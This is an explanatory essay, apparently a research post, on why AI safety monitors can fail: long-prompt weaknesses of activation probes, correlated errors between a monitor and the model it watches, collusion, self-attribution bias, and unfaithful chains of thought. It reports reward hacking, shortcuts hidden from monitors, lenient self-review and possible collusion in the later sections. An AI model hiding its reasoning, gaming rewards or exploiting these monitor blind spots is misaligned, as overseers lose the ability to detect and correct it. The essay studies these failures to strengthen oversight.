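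Some of the probes also use attention, meaning they learn how much weight to give each token in the average. This helps only partly if the average still covers the whole prompt, because many harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones. Suppose a harmful token gets about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Fifty harmful tokens then have 99% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 14% in a prompt of 900,000, and the score falls from almost +4 to −0.3.

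The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines a small network, attention and rolling windows.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
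| Attention probe with rolling windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Changing the combination cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The direction must therefore still have carried a usable signal in long prompts, and the high miss rate came from averaging the scores.

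Kramár and colleagues relaxed the assumption that one direction is enough, but they did not refute it. Besides its other false alarms, their second linear probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. But the selected probe differs from it in several ways, so the nonlinear network may not be the reason for the lower rate. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median score of 0.81 (0.5 is guessing), while earlier researchers' linear classifier scored 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

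Training on long prompts also solved the problem, as the fifth row shows, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best, independently found a solution after about 2,500 attempts, using designs based on maximum scores. But it evaluated the programs partly on long prompts, so this search also depended on somebody having thought to test them.

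Engineers had found the fault before, also through testing. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that averaging probes do worse on long inputs because noise drowns out a short dangerous passage. Their averaging probe for requests about biological weapons did worse than a separate classifier 0.6% of the main model's size. A probe trained in the same way, but using the highest value of a moving average, matched a classifier 2% of the main model's size. The fault is easy to calculate in advance, but only someone already thinking about long prompts would have a reason to do so.

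### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and the language model classifies the rest. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe sent about 8% of cases to the language model (an appendix gives about 3%). The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another setting beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

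A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe is uncertain. In the example with 100,000 tokens, the averaging probe gives the attack nearly the same score as a harmless prompt, so it would clear the attack without passing it to the language model. A stronger second stage therefore wouldn't have fixed the error caused by averaging. Defending against deliberate attacks remains an unsolved problem for both probes and language models.

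### Anthropic's linear probes

Anthropic kept its probes linear and changed how it trained them. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the conversation while the model is still writing, but its training labels apply only to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation open with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

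Anthropic's solution was to average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and weight each window's training error by e raised to its score. A window that scores +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful conversation therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a single high-scoring window in a harmless conversation adds a lot. In use, the probe takes a moving average instead of using windows because that needs less memory.

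The probe also reads every layer of the model at once. It still computes a weighted sum, but the direction now lies in a much larger space. Probes that used fewer layers missed more jailbreaks. The best probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 at catching jailbreaks but flagged more harmless scientific requests. These tests cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of Google's longest prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether the design would work on a whole codebase.

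In Anthropic's cascade, the probe only passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, and the final score for those conversations gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. During a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those passed on. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computing, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low enough to miss fewer attacks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The low refusal rate shows that the system rarely interrupts users, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

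Google's and Anthropic's results show that a linear probe can be good enough for production if it doesn't average over all tokens. They don't show whose design is better, because the two companies tested different models on different kinds of harm.

### Whether the direction keeps its meaning

The changes to how a probe combines its scores all keep the second assumption, that the direction and threshold mean the same in production as in training. When a developer updates a model, the direction seems to hold up better than the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them to later versions. The direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as accurately as before. This is geometrically plausible because a probe that is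 35 degrees off still picks up 82% of the signal.

The thresholds did not transfer between datasets. If a new kind of traffic raises every score by two points, the ranking stays the same, but a threshold of 0 now flags many harmless prompts. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

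*False Sense of Security* (2025) found larger failures in probes that were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That may be right, but a probe with the right direction could also score near zero on a test set containing only harmful prompts if its threshold were too high.

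A model may also not form a single direction until its task requires one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on kinds of attack missing from the probes' training data. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations there. In a Gemma model, this raised the chance that a probe would rank a harmful prompt from a source it wasn't trained on above a harmless one from 74% to 93%. The instruction aligned the directions for different sources, which had been scattered. Two other models already had a shared direction and gained little on this measure. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking whether the prompt was malicious, so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

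Scores along a direction can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. On questions about that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Answers about basic science kept roughly their original scores. Because the truth about consciousness is open to dispute, they repeated the test with a conversation in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, and the scores reversed there too. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

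Nobody has shown that a direction for cyberattacks reverses in this way. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about three times its miss rate for short attacks. But the training data contained only 41 such conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which doesn't rely on a fixed direction, also missed these attacks more often than short ones. The result could therefore be due to too few examples and a harder task, without any change in the direction's meaning.

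## Assuming that a monitor and the monitored model make different mistakes

A second check adds less protection if it does poorly on the same cases as the first. Google's probe and language model, for example, both did poorly on attacks spread over several turns. This is a particular concern for monitors because the monitor and the monitored model are usually both language models trained on similar text.

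Some oversight schemes use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. Calling the monitor trusted combines four claims. Suppose a model rewrites a shop's payment software, and the new version charges some customers twice.

1. Competence: the monitor can recognise the fault when the code is in front of it.
2. Impartiality: it reports the fault no matter which model wrote the code.
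3. Honest evidence: the code and explanations it reads match what the other model really did.
4. Independent errors: it doesn't tend to overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

A monitor may not be impartial if models are lenient towards their own work, and its evidence can mislead it if the monitored model's written reasoning leaves things out. Competence looks easier to test, since a developer can count how many known faults the monitor catches. But that count reflects average performance on the developer's examples, and the monitor may do much worse on the mistakes that the monitored model actually makes.

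### How correlation changes the arithmetic

If two checks each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, they both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is much higher:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%

Here p is the miss rate of each check and r is the correlation between their misses. The second check still catches almost half of the failures that the first misses, but it would catch nine tenths if the misses were independent.

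The same formula applies to a monitor and the model it watches. Suppose a model gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a monitor answers the same questions itself and flags any of the model's answers that differ. A mistake by the model gets through only if the monitor makes it too. If the monitor is also wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, more than half of the model's mistakes get through.

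A less accurate monitor could catch more of the model's mistakes. If it were wrong 30% of the time, independently of the model, both would be wrong on only 3% of questions. But it would also flag correct answers as wrong on 27% of all questions, compared with 4.5% for the more accurate monitor.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single layer that fails 1% of the time.

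Even a weak correlation between failures can make the calculated failure rate far too low. Suppose each of the ten layers fails 10% of the time in total, including 1% of cases in which something disables all ten at once, and that they otherwise fail independently. The correlation between any two layers is only 0.09, but the system fails in 1% of cases, a hundred million times as often as with full independence. An eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

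When several parts fail from the same cause, engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that duplicating equipment protects against a part wearing out but not against a design fault that every copy shares. An aircraft with a triply redundant system once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts.

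### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared design faults by having several teams write the same program separately. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Some real systems used two versions and looked for disagreement, such as railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden, which turned red if two programs gave different results. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with the idea, now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

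The expected gain in reliability depended on separately written programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that they would, because people often make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. They tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

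The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed. One program from the University of California, Irvine failed on 97 inputs. A program from the University of Virginia failed on only 323 inputs, but these included 94 of those 97.

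Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. But this mistake caused only eight joint failures, in which more than one program failed on the same input. In their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson add that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Showing that two programs contain different faults therefore doesn't show that they will fail on different inputs.

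### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published an explanation a few months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

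chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Differences in how hard the cases are can produce the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example. Suppose 18% of cases are hard, and each check independently misses 55% of the hard cases and none of the others. Each check then misses 10% of all cases, and both miss the same 5.5%. This can happen even if the checks share no code, data or designers. A high correlation between two language models therefore doesn't prove that they learned the same errors from the same text.

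Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that nobody can use this formula to predict the reliability of a particular pair, because estimating θ would take a great many programs. Developers have to test the pair as a whole. To be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand cases, they need about 4,600 tests without a failure. If two such systems were independent, they would fail together once in a million cases, but confirming that would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability required of software on which lives depend.

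### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited an experiment of their own in which identical faults were rare.

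Knight and Leveson replied that the relevant question was whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which their critics had not tested statistically. They also noted that the most experienced real-time programmer in their study had made several of the same mistakes as other programmers. The best evidence for their view came from a NASA experiment in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. It used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also found that failures were not independent.

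All these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the task they had studied. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%. The gain was large but much smaller than the theory behind the method implied. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

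### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models' answers matched 60% of the time, versus 33% for random picks. On another with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, versus 13% for random picks.

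This matters for a monitor that compares another model's answers with its own, because a wrong answer escapes notice only when both choose it. Suppose that two models are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, as in the earlier example, and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Mistakes then get through on 3.3% of questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the figure would be 0.33%. (Random picking is a low standard of comparison, since some wrong answers are tempting to everyone.)

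Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A weak monitor that checks a stronger model in this way would therefore raise many false alarms.

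Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because any two models that are right 90% of the time agree on at least 80% of questions. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more often than these independent models would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely.

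For example, suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or 81.3%. If both are right on 85.5% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 3.3%, they agree on 88.8%, and their similarity is 0.40.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. If the pattern holds for monitoring, a developer who upgrades both the model and its monitor may see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will get past the monitor. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

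Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. This may be favouritism, but a judge with the same misconceptions as another model would also mistake that model's wrong answers for correct ones.

When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model gained more when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they accounted for the gap in accuracy between the models. They note that their results do not establish cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

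The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If half of the events happened, two people who each wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging the verdicts of several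 monitors would not remove a bias they all shared.

The measured similarity between models' errors also depends on the task and the format. On 500 calculation problems in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most other models was about 0.38 to 0.54, low compared with other pairs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that part of the pattern in multiple-choice errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. That kind of similarity would not matter to a monitor reading code.

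None of these experiments measured how often a monitor misses another model's harmful actions, so they don't provide the correlation a developer would need for the formula. They also covered only unintentional mistakes, whereas a model acting to avoid detection could choose the actions its monitor was most likely to miss.

### Mixing developers and methods

An obvious remedy is to use a monitor from another company. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of material (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, found 42.7% of the errors. When another developer's model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%.

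The improvement may be due to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than to independence, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than the original model. The errors were also planted, so the experiment shows how much two reviewers overlap, but not whether a reviewer shares the blind spots that led the writer to make mistakes.

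Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a monitor from a different developer helps only a little. After controlling for accuracy, they found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

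*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives a theoretical reason to mix methods instead. If two methods find different inputs hard, as might happen when one reads a program and the other runs it, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose each of two checks misses 55% of its own hard cases, which make up 18% of all cases, and catches all the others. If no case is hard for both, each check still misses about 10% of all cases, but they never miss the same one.

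Keeping methods separate also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements, which separately written programs would not correct.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

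Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Dung and Mai similarly try to find common causes of failure among seven alignment techniques, by judging which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

Besides RLHF, the list includes RLAIF, which uses feedback from an AI system, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering covers steering vectors and related methods. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

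| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
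| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering share only the last of the seven, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on using these two together.

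The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion in their table, but treat both as possible in their discussion. They leave monitoring out of the comparison and regard it as a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. However, a monitor that is itself a language model trained with RLHF may inherit some of the same weaknesses, such as difficulty judging work it could not have done itself.

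## Assuming that a monitor judges impartially and reads honest evidence

A monitor that recognises a fault protects people only if it also reports it. Economists have long studied this problem in people, because firms depend on foremen, auditors and other supervisors who may have reasons to keep quiet.

### Tirole's model of collusion

The standard theory comes from the French economist Jean Tirole, whose *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, with a more formal version published in 1986) describes an organisation with three members. A principal, such as a factory owner, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch the agent. Only the agent knows how hard they work. The principal sees the outcome and the supervisor's report, while the supervisor also sees some evidence about the agent's effort. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces.

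If the principal could see every payment between itself, the supervisor and the agent, honest reports would be cheap to obtain. A supervisor on a fixed salary would gain nothing by lying, so the principal could cut the agent's pay for each reported fault. But if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor, the supervisor may have a reason to lie. Tirole expects most such rewards to be favours rather than money, and cites studies of the French tobacco monopoly in which foremen mostly sided with their workers.

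The supervisor and the agent can gain by colluding whenever they would together receive more from the principal if the evidence stayed hidden. If a report of poor work costs the agent 100 and earns the supervisor nothing, any secret payment between 0 and 100 to suppress the report leaves both better off. In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, so the principal can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor a bonus of at least 100 for reporting the evidence.

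The cost of this bonus depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. Suppose evidence turns up 20% of the time and the supervisor would accept a fixed salary of 100. The bonus averages 20, so a supervisor who didn't mind risk would accept a salary of 80 plus the bonus, and preventing collusion would cost nothing on average. But if the supervisor's satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay, the salary can fall only to about 83, and the principal pays about 3 more on average. Halving the agent's penalty, and the bonus with it, would cut this extra cost to about 0.9 but give the agent less reason to work well.

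In one of Tirole's cases, no bonus works. The principal sees only that the goods arrived and pays the supervisor, who then pays the agent under a private contract. Any scheme that pays the pair less for faulty work also rewards them for reporting fewer faults, so the supervisor is useless at any salary. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds agents who pay the supervisor not to look at all. It finds that the principal can ignore this possibility if looking is cheap and likely to produce information.

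Only some of these premises hold for an AI monitor.

| Premise of the model | Does it hold for an AI monitor? |
|---|---|
| The supervisor sees evidence that the principal does not | Yes, since developers can't read every record themselves |
| The report affects what happens to the agent | Yes, if a flag blocks an action or lowers a training reward |
| The supervisor works for pay | No, though a reward during training can play a similar part |
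| The agent can secretly reward the supervisor | Hardly, if the monitor keeps no memory and reads only what the developer passes on |
| A supervisor with nothing to gain reports truthfully | Not necessarily |
| The agent has no hand in the supervisor's evidence | No, if the monitor reads the agent's own explanations |

The bonus doesn't carry over well to language-model monitors either. It works in the 1986 model because the supervisor can't invent evidence, but a language model can easily describe a fault that isn't there. A developer who rewarded a monitor for every flag would get false alarms. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the flag was correct, and checking that requires cases with known answers.

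Some researchers worry that two AI systems with the same goals would cover for each other without being offered anything in return. The fifth premise can fail even without shared goals, because a monitor with nothing to gain can still be biased.

### When a model rates its own work

Programming assistants often write a piece of code and then review it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They asked ten models, none newer than 2025, to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, and varied how each model encountered the material:

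- In the neutral format, it appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied.
- In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it within one reply.

The clearest results are for corrections to real software, because automatic tests could establish which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its own corrections in the neutral format, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen working correction above a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99, counting ties as half. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The bias raised ratings of faulty code, where a monitor is most needed, more than ratings of working code.

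In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments containing fake maintainer instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the code was presented as its own work. The largest shifts came from a simulated office in which Claude Opus 4 had leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral format and 0 when reviewing it as its own action. Shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer.

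Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and letting the model reason longer did not consistently reduce it.

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples, often written by people or other models, because this lets them establish the correct verdicts in advance. Such tests can miss the bias almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's corrections even when they appeared as its own earlier work. This comparison changes both the judge and the author, but in tests of many model pairs, the bias was also concentrated where one model was both judge and author.

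Suppose a developer blocks any correction that the monitor rates below 6. In testing, the monitor rates another model's faulty correction 4 and blocks it. In use, it rates an equally faulty correction of its own 7 and lets it through. The test used the right threshold and format, but its corrections came from another model. Adding more examples of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in an accuracy estimate that doesn't apply to the monitor's own corrections.

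The simplest remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes somewhat more computation, because the computer can't reuse its calculations from the existing conversation. The size of the bias in practice is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had few natural examples of seriously harmful actions. In simulated encounters with scam emails and similar hazards, they also found some bias towards actions that the model hadn't produced.

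### Judges that prefer familiar text

A judge in a new conversation may still be lenient because it prefers text that resembles its own. Khullar and colleagues review several studies of this self-preference. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and that this recognition was linked to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity: models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, such as their own.

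Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favoured models from their own family, so using a different model from the same family as the monitor only partly solves the problem. Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected errors from other sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

Self-preference can be harmless, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that self-preference harmed judgements disproportionately when the judge's own answer was wrong. As with judges that favour similar models, that result could partly reflect shared mistakes rather than favouritism. Shared mistakes and favouritism have the same effect for a developer deciding whether to trust the monitor.

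### Written reasoning as evidence

Tirole takes the supervisor's observations as given, and the engineer actually has the faulty pieces. A monitor often reads less reliable evidence. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers pass this text to the monitor along with the model's actions.

A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions do not. If a model writes that the tests check only one total, so it will hard-code that total, a monitor can catch the trick even if the code looks ordinary. But this works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour, a property researchers call faithfulness. One reason to expect some faithfulness is that training normally rewards the final result, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look respectable. Another is that models seem to need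 the written steps to solve hard problems, just as most people need paper for long division.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints to exam questions and checking whether models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers the hints suggested, the models often made up arguments for those answers.

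These percentages may overstate the problem. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

Contradictions are much rarer on ordinary questions. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one public model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very unfaithful on one test and almost perfectly faithful on the other, so neither figure can serve as a monitor's general error rate.

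### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a case in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

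According to the model's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the mistake occurred in a small training run that did not feed into any product, so it did not affect Gemini 4 Argon. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If that increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures imply the following for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start.

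| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A developer who watched only the vocabulary would have thought that the penalty was working, when the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose success is worth 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.6 points. On average, an honest attempt then scores 0.4, an open shortcut 0.3 and a silent shortcut 0.9. Training therefore favours the silent shortcut, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to hide. If the penalty can't depend on the reasoning, open and silent shortcuts score the same, so training doesn't directly favour silence. This fits Google's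 comparison run, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant when the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards.

Google draws the lesson that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to repair training tasks that allow shortcuts. Under this policy, a developer who catches a model misbehaving can't use the most obvious method of training the behaviour away. Anthropic's similar accident with Mythos 5 suggests that the policy is also harder to follow than to adopt.

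Keeping an agent's reasoning out of its reward removes one source of pressure on that reasoning but leaves others, so it may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule still earns more on average than obeying it, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never depends directly on the reasoning.

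### How informative reasoning still is

Even at the end of Google's faulty run, the model mentioned 64% of its shortcuts. Google rates monitoring written reasoning among its most effective techniques. Exame cites other experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitoring actions alone missed.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tests whether models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the reasoning instructions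 in only 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. Training on problems with checkable answers reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten, though larger open-weight models had more control than smaller ones.

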